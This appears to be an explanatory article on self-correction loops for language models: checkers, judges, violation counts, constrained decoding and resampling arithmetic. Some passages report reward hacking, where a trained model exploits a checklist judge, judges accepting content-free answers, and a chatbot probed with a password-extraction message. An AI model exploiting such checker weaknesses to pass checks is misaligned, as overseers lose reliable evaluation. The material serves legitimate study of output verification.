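# Self-correction loops in language model generation: checking drafts, regenerating them and choosing the one with the fewest violations

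## What a generate, check and regenerate loop does

In a self-correction loop, a program checks a language model's text against a list of requirements and has the model write another if the check fails. The loop stops when a text passes or after a set number of attempts. If none passes, many loops return the text with the fewest detected faults. Developers use these loops to enforce a length, a data format or a safety rule, and to keep false statements out of the model's output.

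The generator is the model that writes, and each complete text it produces is a draft. The checker is whatever inspects the drafts. A violation is a requirement that a draft fails to meet.

In an invented example, a shop wants a notice for a small fan heater and sends the generator the manufacturer's specification sheet and four requirements. The notice must be at most 100 words long, avoid the word "guaranteed", include the sentence "Do not cover this heater", and make no claims about the heater that the sheet doesn't support. The program allows three attempts.

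Draft 1 is 118 words long. It contains the phrase "guaranteed warmth in minutes" and a claim that the heater will cut heating bills by a third, a figure that isn't on the sheet. The program sends the draft back to the generator with the checker's report of three violations. Draft 2 fixes all three and is only 91 words long, partly because the generator has dropped the warning. Draft 3 restores the warning, but it is 104 words long and includes the description "near-silent", although the sheet has no noise figure.

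| | Words (limit 100) | "Guaranteed" | Warning | Unsupported claim | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft 1 | 118 | present | present | lower bills | 3 |
| Draft 2 | 91 | absent | missing | none | 1 |
| Draft 3 | 104 | absent | present | "near-silent" | 2 |

The attempts have run out, so the program returns draft 2, and the shop gets a tidy notice with no safety warning. This happens because the selection rule only counts violations, so a missing warning counts the same as four extra words.

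The whole procedure fits in a few lines:

```
feedback = nothing
tried    = empty list

repeat up to N times:
    draft  = generate(request, feedback)
    report = check(draft, requirements)
    if report lists no violations:
        return draft
    add (draft, report) to tried
    feedback = nothing, or the draft, or the draft and its report

return the draft in tried with the fewest violations
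```

A draft passes the stopping test only if it satisfies every requirement. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, write this test as a product, $J(x,y)=\prod_{c} c(y)$, where $c(y)$ is 1 if draft $y$ for task $x$ satisfies requirement $c$ and 0 if it doesn't. One zero makes the product zero, so draft 2 gets the same score as a draft that fails every requirement. Only the final selection, in the last line of the pseudocode, takes into account how many requirements a draft violates.

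The developer has to choose a checker and decide what information about a failed draft to give the generator. A short program can count words and search for "guaranteed", but judging whether the sheet supports a claim takes a person or another call to a language model. In resampling, the generator receives no information about the failure and writes again from the original request. In revision, which the heater example used, it receives the failed draft, usually with a report.

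A loop also needs a rule for when to stop. It can run for a fixed number of attempts, or end early once the drafts no longer change. If every draft fails, the program can return the last one, the best one or nothing, or it can raise an error, which would have been better in the heater example.

### Why the same request gives different drafts

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software running it normally draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Each draw affects the probabilities for all later ones, so changing one word in the opening sentence can lead to a different draft.

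A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draws are. If the model's raw score for token $i$ is $z_i$, then at temperature $T$ the probability of that token is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities of 70% and 30% at $T=1$. Lowering $T$ to 0.5 changes the probabilities to about 84% and 16%, while raising $T$ to 2 changes them to about 60% and 40%. As $T$ approaches zero, the software always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

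Resampling makes little sense with greedy decoding, since the same prompt produces the same draft. Revision can still work, because adding the failed draft and the report changes the model's input. *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) used a revision loop with greedy decoding throughout its question-answering experiments and got substantially better answers.

Developers now have less control over how much drafts vary. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 reject any request that sets a non-default temperature, according to Anthropic's release notes, *Claude Platform* (2026). Anthropic tells developers to leave the setting out for the newer Claude Fable 5.2. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5 models*, a user posted an error message from a model that accepted only a temperature of 1. Drafts can still differ at the default setting, but developers using these models can't raise the temperature to get more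 variety when three attempts come back nearly alike.

If software saves a model's answers to avoid paying for them twice, a retry will return the draft that just failed. The retry tools in DSPy, an open-source framework for building programs out of language-model calls, avoid this by giving each attempt a different identifier, according to the documentation page *Output Refinement*.

### Why a model can catch a mistake it has just made

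A model can find faults in a text it was unable to write properly because checking is a different task from writing. The generator has to satisfy every requirement at once while writing token by token, without going back. A checker reads the finished text and can take one requirement at a time. For example, checking whether a notice includes a warning is easier than writing a persuasive notice in under 100 words that includes it.

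In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had one model draft, criticise and rewrite its own work. Their results are consistent with the idea that this loop helps when errors are easy to make and easy to spot. One task asked for a sentence containing up to 30 given concepts, where a model can easily leave one out but the omission is easy to detect. GPT-4's score on this task rose from 15 to 45.

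On mathematics, the same procedure raised scores by 0 to 0.2 percentage points, depending on the model. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. When an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong, the gain exceeded 5 points. These results agree with other work from 2023, which found that models often failed to correct their own reasoning. A wrong step in a plausible argument is harder to spot than a forgotten word, because finding it takes much the same skill as avoiding it.

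A checker can also succeed because it has information that the generator lacked. Gou and colleagues let the model use a search engine before criticising its answer, then repeated the experiment with the model inventing its own evidence. The table gives F1 scores on three sets of questions. F1 measures the word overlap between an answer and the reference answer.

| Model and question set | First answer | Corrected with search | Corrected without search |
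|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003, AmbigNQ | 58.6 | 64.9 | 58.3 |
| text-davinci-003, TriviaQA | 74.5 | 80.6 | 74.7 |
| text-davinci-003, HotpotQA | 46.1 | 50.5 | 46.1 |
| ChatGPT, AmbigNQ | 64.3 | 74.9 | 67.3 |
| ChatGPT, TriviaQA | 79.2 | 81.7 | 79.9 |
| ChatGPT, HotpotQA | 42.8 | 52.9 | 46.1 |

For text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, nearly all of the improvement came from the search results. ChatGPT improved somewhat from rereading alone, but on each set this gain was less than a third of its gain with search.

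### Blocking errors while the text is being written

Constrained decoding deals with violations earlier, while the model is generating the text. Before the model picks each token, the software works out which tokens could still lead to a text that fits a formal grammar and sets the probability of all others to zero. A finished text therefore always fits the grammar. Developers use this mostly for machine-readable output such as database queries or JSON, a standard format for structured data. Anthropic made a feature of this kind, structured outputs, generally available for several Claude models in January 2026.

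Masking guarantees valid output, but it can change the relative probabilities of the valid strings, as *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates with a toy grammar. A model writes five binary digits, choosing 0 or 1 with equal probability each time. The grammar accepts 00000 and every string that begins with 1, so 17 of the 32 possible strings are valid. If a program let the model write freely and discarded the invalid strings, each valid string would have probability 1/17. With masking, both digits are legal at the first step, so the model picks 0 half the time. The mask then forces four more zeros, which gives 00000 a probability of 1/2. This happens because the mask checks only whether the text is legal so far, not how likely the model is to complete it validly.

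The resampling form of the loop discards invalid drafts and tries again, which preserves the model's relative probabilities among valid texts. On average, it needs 32/17 drafts in the toy case, a little under two, but would need a thousand if only one draft in a thousand were valid. Özgü and colleagues propose a compromise that uses a small trained model to estimate which tokens are likely to lead to valid endings and adjusts the mask's probabilities accordingly. By a standard measure of divergence, this brought the output four to five times closer to the right distribution than masking did, and it took at most 1.25 times as long.

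In the shop example, a mask could keep "guaranteed" out of the notice and make the warning appear word for word. It could also enforce the word limit, but only by cutting the text off at the hundredth word, whether or not the notice was complete. It can't check whether a specification sheet supports a claim. The loop can handle any requirement for which someone can supply a checker, including that one, but all N drafts may still fail. The two methods are easy to combine, using a mask for the format and a loop for the content.

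### From critique prompts to validation libraries

Before 2023, systems that refined their own drafts typically used a separate model trained to do so. Four papers published between December 2022 and May 2023 showed how much systems could refine their drafts with prompts alone.

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), the earliest of these papers, used the loop to make training data for a less harmful model. The researchers at Anthropic gave a model a prompt designed to provoke a harmful answer, then asked it to criticise its answer against a principle and rewrite it. They ran the criticism and rewrite four times per prompt, each time with a principle drawn at random from 16, and trained a new model on the rewrites. They set no pass mark, so the loop never stopped early.

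The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the rewrites were generally less harmful than the originals. For the larger models, leaving out the critique made little difference, which suggests that the improvement came mostly from the instruction to rewrite. Scores for pure helpfulness fell as the number of rewrites grew.

Madaan and colleagues applied critique and revision to live answers and added a stopping test. Their loop ran for at most four rounds, kept every earlier draft and comment in the prompt, and returned the last draft. It improved results by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks. The last draft wasn't always the best. When the task was to invent acronyms, a rewrite could improve one quality but worsen another, so they had the model score several qualities and used the scores to select the output.

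*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) tested retrying with agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps. After a failure, the program restarted the task and gave the agent short written lessons about what had gone wrong, keeping only the latest one to three. In a simulated household, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 rounds of trials, with a crude checker that stepped in when the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. On a set of factual questions, the program decided whether to retry by comparing the agent's answer with the reference answer. A system in real use has no such reference, so the 20-point gain on those questions shows what retrying can achieve with a nearly ideal checker.

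CRITIC added outside tools, using a search engine to check facts and a code interpreter to check mathematical programs. Its published algorithm returns the first answer that passes the critique. If no answer passes, it returns the last rewrite without checking it.

*DSPy Assertions* (Singhvi, Shetty and colleagues, 2023) brought the loop to the DSPy programming library with two commands for stating a requirement, `Assert` and `Suggest`. When an output fails the requirement, both commands put the failed output and an error message into the next prompt. If the retries run out, `Assert` halts the program, while `Suggest` logs a warning and continues. With such checks, the share of generated quizzes in valid JSON rose from 37.6% to 98.8%.

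DSPy now marks those commands as deprecated and unsupported. Since version 2.6, their replacements have been `BestOfN`, which resamples, and `Refine`, which has the model write advice for the next attempt. Each takes a scoring function, a threshold and a maximum number of attempts. According to DSPy, they return the first draft that reaches the threshold or, if none does, the one with the highest score, so a developer who relied on `Assert` to stop bad outputs must now check for them separately.

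Guardrails AI, another open-source library, attaches checks called validators to a model's output and lets the developer choose what happens when a check fails. Its *Validator OnFail Actions* page lists these options: ask the model again, repair the text by program, delete the offending field, return nothing, raise an error, or only log the problem. Repair by program is fast but crude. In the page's example, a filter for rude words turns "damn you!" into "you!".

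If the retries run out, the result is flagged as a failure, and Guardrails AI's *Validation Outcome* warns that its text may be invalid. A developer who ignores the flag can still publish that text. For complicated applications, Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation* recommends raising an error instead of retrying or repairing automatically, so that the developer can handle each kind of failure differently. The validators also need maintenance. Some used to run on the company's servers, and Guardrails AI's *Migrating to 0.11.0* told developers to run those models themselves or host them elsewhere before the servers shut down on August 6, 2026.

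*Validating Outputs*, a tutorial by the AI company Cohere and the Guardrails AI team, shows a real run of this loop. The model had to turn a doctor's note into structured data, giving the affected area as "Head", "Face", "Neck" or "Chest". It wrote "Face & Head". The Guardrails library returned that value with an error message listing the permitted choices, and the model's second attempt, "Face", passed. The doctor had described a rash on the face and hair, so the accepted answer was less complete than the rejected one.

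A loop's success also depends on the model that generates the drafts. Jiang and colleagues gave 19 models up to eight revisions each on tasks with requirements for length, wording and sentence structure. After each draft, a program correctly reported every remaining violation. The average share of tasks completed ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B, a small open model, to 99.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

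## How violations are detected and counted

Jiang and colleagues used requirements that a program could check without error. Checkers for less mechanical requirements, such as a friendly tone, make mistakes, so the reported number of violations depends on the checker as well as the draft.

### Programs, trained classifiers and model judges

| Checker | Receives | Returns | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
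| Program | the draft, sometimes with a reference answer or a set of tests | pass or fail, often with the location of the fault | length, banned or compulsory wording, data formats, code that must run |
| Trained classifier | the draft, often with the request | a score, which the developer turns into a verdict with a cut-off | one fixed property with many labelled examples, such as abusive language |
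| Model judge | the request, the draft and one or more requirements in words | yes or no for each requirement, often with reasons | support from a source, tone, relevance, completeness |

An exact checker, such as a word counter, is always correct about the requirement as written, but the developer may have wanted something different. A search for "guaranteed" passes a notice containing "we guarantee warmth", and a word counter has to treat "near-silent" as either one word or two. Gupta and Joshi point out in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of 58 studies of checkers' errors, that even proof checkers have this limit. A proof checker certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but that statement may not express the intended problem.

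Programs that compare an answer with a reference tend to reject correct answers, since they may not treat "0.5" and "1/2" as equal. Gupta and Joshi cite a 2026 audit by Xin, in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. Programs that run tests on computer code tend to accept wrong code, because it can pass an incomplete set of tests. Gupta and Joshi also cite Rajan (2026), in which an automated attacker searched for wrong fixes to problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark. For 28.5% of the sampled problems, it found a wrong fix that passed the tests.

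A trained classifier learns from labelled examples to recognise a property and returns a score. A stricter cut-off catches more violations but also fails more good drafts. Classifiers usually need far less computation to run than a large language model, but a new kind of requirement normally requires new examples.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language-model judges with specialised decision models that check text against written criteria. The decision models were cheaper and faster, but the two often made the same mistakes. Three language-model judges each assessed 84 cases that one decision model had got wrong with high confidence. They repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected under the paper's baseline.

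With a model judge, the developer can add a requirement by writing a sentence. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the judge receives the instruction, the draft and one requirement, and returns 1 if the draft meets the requirement and 0 if it doesn't. In that paper, having the judges write out their reasons before the verdict improved accuracy. A loop can also pass those reasons to the generator.

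Sometimes a judge returns no usable verdict. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 210 short science answers against lists of ten points, and 30 of its replies didn't contain ten clear verdicts. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models judged feedback on students' programs and gave no usable label in 9.7% of cases. A loop has to treat a missing verdict either as a violation, which may waste a retry, or as a pass, which lets an unchecked draft through.

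Many loops combine these checkers, using a program to check the word limit and a judge to check the tone. Some judges write and run their own code to check mechanical requirements.

### From a request to a checklist

Suppose the shop asks for "a friendly notice of at most 100 words that gives the heater's wattage and cable length, and mentions the timer if it has one". The request contains five requirements:

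1. The notice has at most 100 words.
2. It gives the correct wattage.
3. It gives the correct cable length.
4. If the specification sheet lists a timer, the notice mentions it.
5. The tone is friendly.

A program can check the first line. The last line needs a person or a model to judge it, and either may disagree with the shop about what counts as friendly.

Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) built checklists in much this way for *IF-RewardBench*, a test of how well judges assess instruction following. A language model split each request into requirements, and people corrected the result. The finished lists averaged 5.4 requirements. Judges found conditional requirements, such as the one about the timer, and chains of dependent steps harder to check than simple requirements.

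The wattage and the cable length get separate lines because judges often accept answers that meet only half of a compound requirement. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to satisfy checklists on medical and scientific questions, using a judge's verdicts as the reward. They compared those verdicts with those of three stronger judges. In 53,447 cases, the training judge had accepted something that all three rejected. In 32.9% of these cases, the requirement had two parts and the answer met only one. In others, the judge gave credit for a claim that the answer never made, or accepted an answer that was merely on the right topic.

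Some requirements cannot be checked. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) removed about 6% of the lines in existing checklists because they were ambiguous or unverifiable. For example, nobody can check whether a report uses the "most up-to-date" information if the line gives no date or source.

Pan and colleagues found that judges also do better with one line at a time, although this takes more calls. The difference depends on how much the judge has to read. When Peng and colleagues tested judges on long records of programming work, every judge lost accuracy once a call contained four or five requirements, often by ten points or more. On much shorter research reports, accuracy changed only slightly, sometimes rising and sometimes falling.

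### What a missing requirement costs

The loop can't detect violations of requirements that aren't on its checklist, even those that would be obvious to a reader. Hedayati Pirouzan (2026) measured this with electronic circuits in *Validation and Simulation Catch Different Errors*. GPT-4o-mini designed 150 circuits in a structured data format, with a repair loop for wiring faults, and each finished circuit went through four checks.

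| Check | Circuits that passed |
|---|---|
| The description fits the data format | 98.0% |
| The circuit has a ground, no loose terminals and no shorted source | 82.7% |
| The circuit runs in a simulator | 88.7% |
| The circuit contains the requested parts | 74.0% |

Checking only the format would have accepted nearly everything. Adding the simulator would not have been enough, because 16 circuits that the wiring check had rejected ran in it without any warning. Twelve of these had exactly the requested parts but left one terminal unconnected.

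To see what such a fault can do, Hedayati Pirouzan built a circuit with two equal resistors that should halve a 5-volt supply, and left one end of the lower resistor loose. The simulator reported 5.00 volts instead of 2.50, with no error message. The wiring check was incomplete too, passing seven circuits that the simulator could not run. None of the four checks tests whether a circuit does its job, so a circuit with a perfect score might still not work as intended.

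A stronger model avoided most of these errors. All of its circuits passed the format and wiring checks, and 95.3% had the right parts. But both models produced a fault that the wiring check couldn't detect.

A long checklist can still miss problems if all its items check for the same kind of thing. Mahmoud and colleagues used checklists that mostly rewarded answers for including particular content. Judges using the checklists preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without them preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The researchers attribute this to the checklists' emphasis on including content, though their evidence is correlational.

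An experiment by Park, Deng and colleagues in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) suggests that a catch-all line, such as "the draft contains no errors", is a poor way to close such gaps when the errors are omissions. They made copies of step-by-step explanations of moral judgments about images and planted one error in each, by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. A model judge then looked for errors under three sets of instructions.

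| Instruction to the judge | False alarms on sound explanations | Omissions found | Contradictions found | Inventions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look for a factual or logical error | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% |
| Look for these three kinds of error, with definitions | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Also check for a missing premise | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

Defining the three kinds of error raised the detection of omissions from 31% to 79% without adding false alarms. A contradiction appears in a specific sentence, but an omission does not, so it helps to tell the judge what should be there. The third instruction pushed the judge harder, and it then objected to half of the sound explanations and missed more of the other errors. The approach also requires the developer to know in advance what the generator is likely to leave out.

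### The violation vector, the count and joint success

For a checklist of $n$ requirements, the checker's report on draft $y$ is a vector

$$v(y) = (v_1, v_2, \dots, v_n),$$

where $v_k$ is 1 if the checker reports a violation of requirement $k$ and 0 if it doesn't. The violation count is the sum, $V(y)=\sum_k v_k$. Joint success means that $V(y)=0$, so that one draft meets every requirement. This is the same test as the product that Jiang and colleagues use.

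The original heater example listed the requirements in this order: the word limit, the banned word, the warning and unsupported claims. The vectors for the three drafts are (1, 1, 0, 1), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1), which sum to 3, 1 and 2 violations. Each requirement was met by at least one draft, but no draft met all four.

A response meets all of its requirements much less often than it meets any single one. In IF-RewardBench, the models' responses met 74.6% of requirements. If each requirement had that chance of being met independently of the others, a response would meet all five on a typical list only $0.746^5 \approx 23\%$ of the time. Failures in real drafts tend to occur together, so the actual rate is somewhat higher, but it is still far below 74.6%.

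Replacing the sum with a weighted sum, $\sum_k w_k v_k$, lets a missing warning count for more than a few extra words. If the safety warning has a weight of 5 and the other requirements have a weight of 1, draft 2 scores 5, draft 1 scores 3 and draft 3 scores 2. Draft 3 now wins because it has the lowest score. It includes the warning, but also an invented claim about noise. Someone still has to choose the weights, which here means deciding that a missing warning is five times as bad as an invented claim.

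Wen and colleagues ranked responses without choosing weights. They put one response above another only if it met every requirement the other met and at least one more. By this rule, draft 3 ranks above draft 1, because it fixes the banned word and breaks nothing new. Draft 2 can't be ranked against either, since it alone lacks the warning. The rule avoids arbitrary trade-offs between requirements, but a program using it often can't pick a best draft.

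### False acceptance and false rejection

So far, $v_k$ is only what the checker reports, and the checker can be wrong. If it passes a draft that violates a requirement (a false acceptance), the loop ends with a faulty draft. If it fails a draft that meets the requirements (a false rejection), the loop retries unnecessarily and may replace a good draft with a worse one.

Most of the 14 judges that Jain and colleagues tested accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback items but typically caught less than 25% of the invalid ones. About 7.5% of items were invalid. The table applies those rates to 1,000 items.

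| | Checker passes it | Checker fails it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 888 | 37 false rejections | 925 |
| Invalid | 56 false acceptances | 19 | 75 |

This judge classifies 907 of 1,000 items correctly (90.7%), while a checker that passed everything would score 92.5%. The judge catches so few faults that the share of invalid items falls only from 7.5% of all items to about 5.9% of those that pass. Of the 56 items it rejects, 37 are valid, so most retries would replace good feedback.

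Researchers often report balanced accuracy instead, which is the average of the success rates on valid and invalid items. For this judge, it is 60.5%, not far above the 50% that guessing would give. The score shows that the judge performs poorly but not which kind of error it mostly makes, since a checker that rejected nearly everything could have the same score. Developers need both error rates, because they vary widely between checkers.

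| Checker | Material | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-matching program | MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems | 0% | 10.4% | Gupta and Joshi |
| Language model | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | Gupta and Joshi |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a trained scoring model | correct and deliberately corrupted answers | 2.0% | 39.2% | Gupta and Joshi |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | points in science answers | 10.4% | 0.1% | Zhu |
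| 14 model judges, typical values | feedback on students' programs | over 75% | under 4% | Jain and colleagues |

The language model and AceMath-7B-RM have similar balanced accuracies, 75% and 79%, but one accepts a third of the wrong answers, while the other rejects two-fifths of the right ones. Overall accuracy also doesn't show which kind of error Claude Haiku 4.5 makes. It was wrong on only 4.72% of points, but nearly all of those errors were false acceptances.

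Gupta and Joshi take the first two rows from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and the third from a paper by El Mansouri and colleagues (2026). Their synthesis also includes a paper by Zhao and colleagues (2025), which tested how easily judges accept answers with no content. When the answer was only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase, Llama-3-70B wrongly accepted it 80.6% of the time on average, and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. A generator that hasn't learned to exploit its judge will seldom write such answers, so these rates apply more to a judge under attack than to a judge in an ordinary loop.

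Cai and colleagues model a checker with two probabilities: $\rho_0$ for accepting something wrong and $\rho_1$ for rejecting something right. Applied to every line of a checklist, these show how errors distort the count. If a draft really violates $V$ of $n$ requirements, the checker will on average report

$$(1-\rho_0)V + \rho_1(n-V) = \rho_1 n + (1-\rho_0-\rho_1)V$$

violations. The first version adds the real violations that the checker catches to the ones it imagines.

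Zhu's measurements fit the formula well. The science answers lacked 4.55 of the ten points on average, so the formula predicts that the count will be about 0.47 too low, and the measured shortfall was 0.46.

The factor $1-\rho_0-\rho_1$ determines how much of a real difference between drafts shows up in the counts. The factor is 0.21 with error rates of 75% and 4%, like those of the typical judge of code feedback. Two drafts that differ by five real violations would then differ by about one reported violation. If the factor is zero, the count carries no information about the draft.

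False rejections matter more on long checklists. If a checker wrongly fails 5% of the requirements that a draft meets, and its errors are independent, a perfect draft has a 40% chance ($1-0.95^{10}$) of failing at least one of ten requirements. Lowering the false rejection rate to 0.1%, as in Zhu's test, reduces this to 1%. The judge in that test would still pass a draft with one real violation about one time in ten.

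A judge's errors cluster on particular checklist lines. In Zhu's test, five of the 130 lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors. Zhu recommends reporting both error rates for each line. A developer can then see which lines to rewrite.

### How good model judges are

IF-RewardBench measures judges against human labels on 842 requests, with responses from 16 language models. The F1 score for each kind of verdict combines the share of the judge's verdicts that are correct with the share of true cases the judge finds. The ranking score compares the judge's ordering of several responses with the human ordering, where 1 means full agreement and 0 means no relation.

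| Judge | F1, requirements met | F1, requirements violated | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.751 | 0.297 | 0.089 |

The judges differed much more at finding violations, which is what a loop uses them for, than at confirming success. People also scored lower on violations, so part of the difficulty lies in the task. Judges did best on numbers and formats, which a program could often check anyway, and worst on style and suitability for a situation. They also had more trouble with longer checklists and with responses from stronger models.

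GPT-5 mini ranked responses better with a checklist, scoring 0.519 when it checked requirements one by one and 0.456 when it compared whole responses. Trained scoring models, which gave an overall score without a checklist, all had ranking scores below 0.2.

Pan and colleagues concentrated on requirements that four judges had repeatedly disagreed about. On this hard set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 55.7%, GPT-5.1 72.3% and OpenAI's o3 84.8%. The lead for o3 is hard to interpret because o3 was one of the two models that set the reference labels. People who checked a sample from the whole benchmark agreed with 85% of the labels. Because the hard set was deliberately difficult, the low scores would overstate the error rate on an ordinary checklist.

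Peng and colleagues used human labels for all 2,458 verdicts on research reports and records of programming agents' work. Their results for models available in May 2026 are considerably better. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest balanced accuracy on the reports, at 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 on the programming records, at 89.4%. Human annotators averaged 94.5% and 90.5% respectively against the final labels, so the best judges were about as reliable as a trained person. The programming records averaged 49,400 tokens, seven times the length of the reports, and a judge might have to examine every action in a record to check a single rule.

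Cheap judges can be far worse than these. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several judges' verdicts on scientific answers with the majority verdict of their three stronger models. GPT-5 wrongly marked a requirement as met in 4.1% of verdicts and wrongly marked one as violated in 2.9%. The figures were 19.8% and 4.4% for GPT-4o mini, and 31.0% and 1.5% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small open model. These are shares of all verdicts, so the false acceptance rates among violated requirements alone would be higher.

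Peng and colleagues read through the mistakes of leading judges and found two main types. In partial satisfaction, the judge accepts incomplete evidence as if it met the whole requirement, which produces a false acceptance. In requirement expansion, the judge fails the draft for not meeting a condition that the requirement doesn't contain, such as particular wording, which produces a false rejection.

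Which type is more common depends on the model and the task. On programming records, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional steps as compulsory, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 was permissive and Claude Opus 4.7 was strict. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge will be as strict on a new task as it was on the last. Telling the judge to be strict also has unpredictable effects. On programming records, the instruction raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2.

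These three leading judges mostly made different mistakes. Their sets of errors overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on programming records. Most errors did recur in the comparison of decision models and language-model judges, but those errors were selected because the decision model had made them with high confidence. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* suggests that in these cases the wording of the criterion may point clearly to one answer while the human label gives another. If so, a different judge would give the same answer, and the developer would have to rewrite the requirement.

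## Retrying until a draft passes

Resampling until a draft passes makes the loop more likely to return a draft. But for any one request, a draft accepted on the fifth attempt is no more likely to be good than one accepted on the first. The share of good drafts and the rates at which the checker passes bad drafts and rejects good ones determine both the quality of accepted drafts and the number of drafts the loop writes.

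### The arithmetic of resampling

Suppose a share $p$ of the generator's drafts for a request are good, meaning they meet every requirement. The checker accepts a good draft with probability $b$ and a bad one with probability $a$, so $a$ is the false acceptance rate and $1-b$ is the false rejection rate. Here both rates apply to whole drafts rather than single requirements. Each attempt has three possible outcomes.

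| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| The draft is good and the checker accepts it | $pb$ |
| The draft is bad and the checker accepts it | $(1-p)a$ |
| The checker rejects the draft | $r = 1-pb-(1-p)a$ |

After a rejection, the generator starts again from the original request, so the next attempt has the same three probabilities. The loop reaches attempt $k$ only if the previous $k-1$ drafts all failed, which has probability $r^{k-1}$. Adding up the chances of accepting a bad draft at each attempt gives the error rate among accepted drafts:

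$$(1-p)a\,(1+r+r^2+\dots) = \frac{(1-p)a}{1-r} = \frac{(1-p)a}{pb+(1-p)a}.$$

The expected number of drafts is $1+r+r^2+\dots$, which equals $1/(pb+(1-p)a)$.

In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol (2024) measured all three quantities for a chatbot guarding a password. When they sent it a message designed to extract the password, 22% of its answers revealed something about it, so $p=0.78$. A model judge approved 95.3% of the safe answers ($b=0.953$) and 18.4% of the unsafe ones ($a=0.184$).

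Out of 10,000 drafts, this judge would accept about 7,433 safe ones and 405 unsafe ones, so 5.2% of the accepted drafts would be unsafe. If the chatbot replaced the 2,162 rejected drafts, the judge would accept about 1,695 of the new ones, and 5.2% of those accepted would also be unsafe. Retrying until a draft passes takes 1.28 drafts per answer on average. Checking a draft cost 1.41 times as much as writing it, so the loop costs about 3.1 times as much as an unchecked answer.

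The ratio of bad to good drafts shows more directly what the checker contributes:

$$\frac{\text{bad accepted}}{\text{good accepted}} = \frac{1-p}{p}\times\frac{a}{b}.$$

The password judge cuts the ratio of bad drafts to good ones by about four fifths, whatever the generator's success rate. The share of accepted drafts that are bad still depends on that rate. If 95% of drafts were good, only 1% of the accepted ones would be bad, but that share would rise to 63% if only 10% of drafts were good.

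The next table applies the error rates of several checkers to a generator whose drafts are bad 22% of the time. The last three pairs of rates come from the previous section. Researchers measured them on other material, so the results are illustrations, not predictions.

| Checker | False acceptance | False rejection | Bad among accepted | Drafts per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password judge | 18.4% | 4.7% | 5.2% | 1.28 |
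| Language model on MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 10.2% | 1.37 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.9% | 2.09 |
| Typical judge of feedback on students' programs | 75% | 4% | 18.1% | 1.09 |

One of the two mathematics checkers whose rates Gupta and Joshi collected lets through eleven times as many bad drafts as the other. The stricter checker is usually the better choice if generating another draft takes little compute, because extra drafts make up for its false rejections.

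### What an attempt limit changes

With a limit of $N$ attempts, the chance that every draft fails is $r^N$. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a loop that returns nothing in that case. Raising the limit makes this outcome less likely but does not change the error rate among accepted drafts.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, work out what happens if the program returns the last draft regardless. The probability of returning a bad draft is then

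$$(1-p)a\,\frac{1-r^N}{1-r} + r^{N-1}(1-p)(1-a),$$

where the part after the plus sign is the chance that all the earlier drafts failed and the last one is bad and fails as well. The average number of drafts is $(1-r^N)/(1-r)$. For the password judge, the formulas give these figures:

| Attempt limit | Average drafts | No draft accepted | Unsafe, if the program returns nothing after the last failure | Unsafe, if it returns the last draft |
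|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 21.6% | 5.2% of answers | 22.0% |
| 2 | 1.22 | 4.7% | 5.2% of answers | 8.8% |
| 3 | 1.26 | 1.0% | 5.2% of answers | 6.0% |
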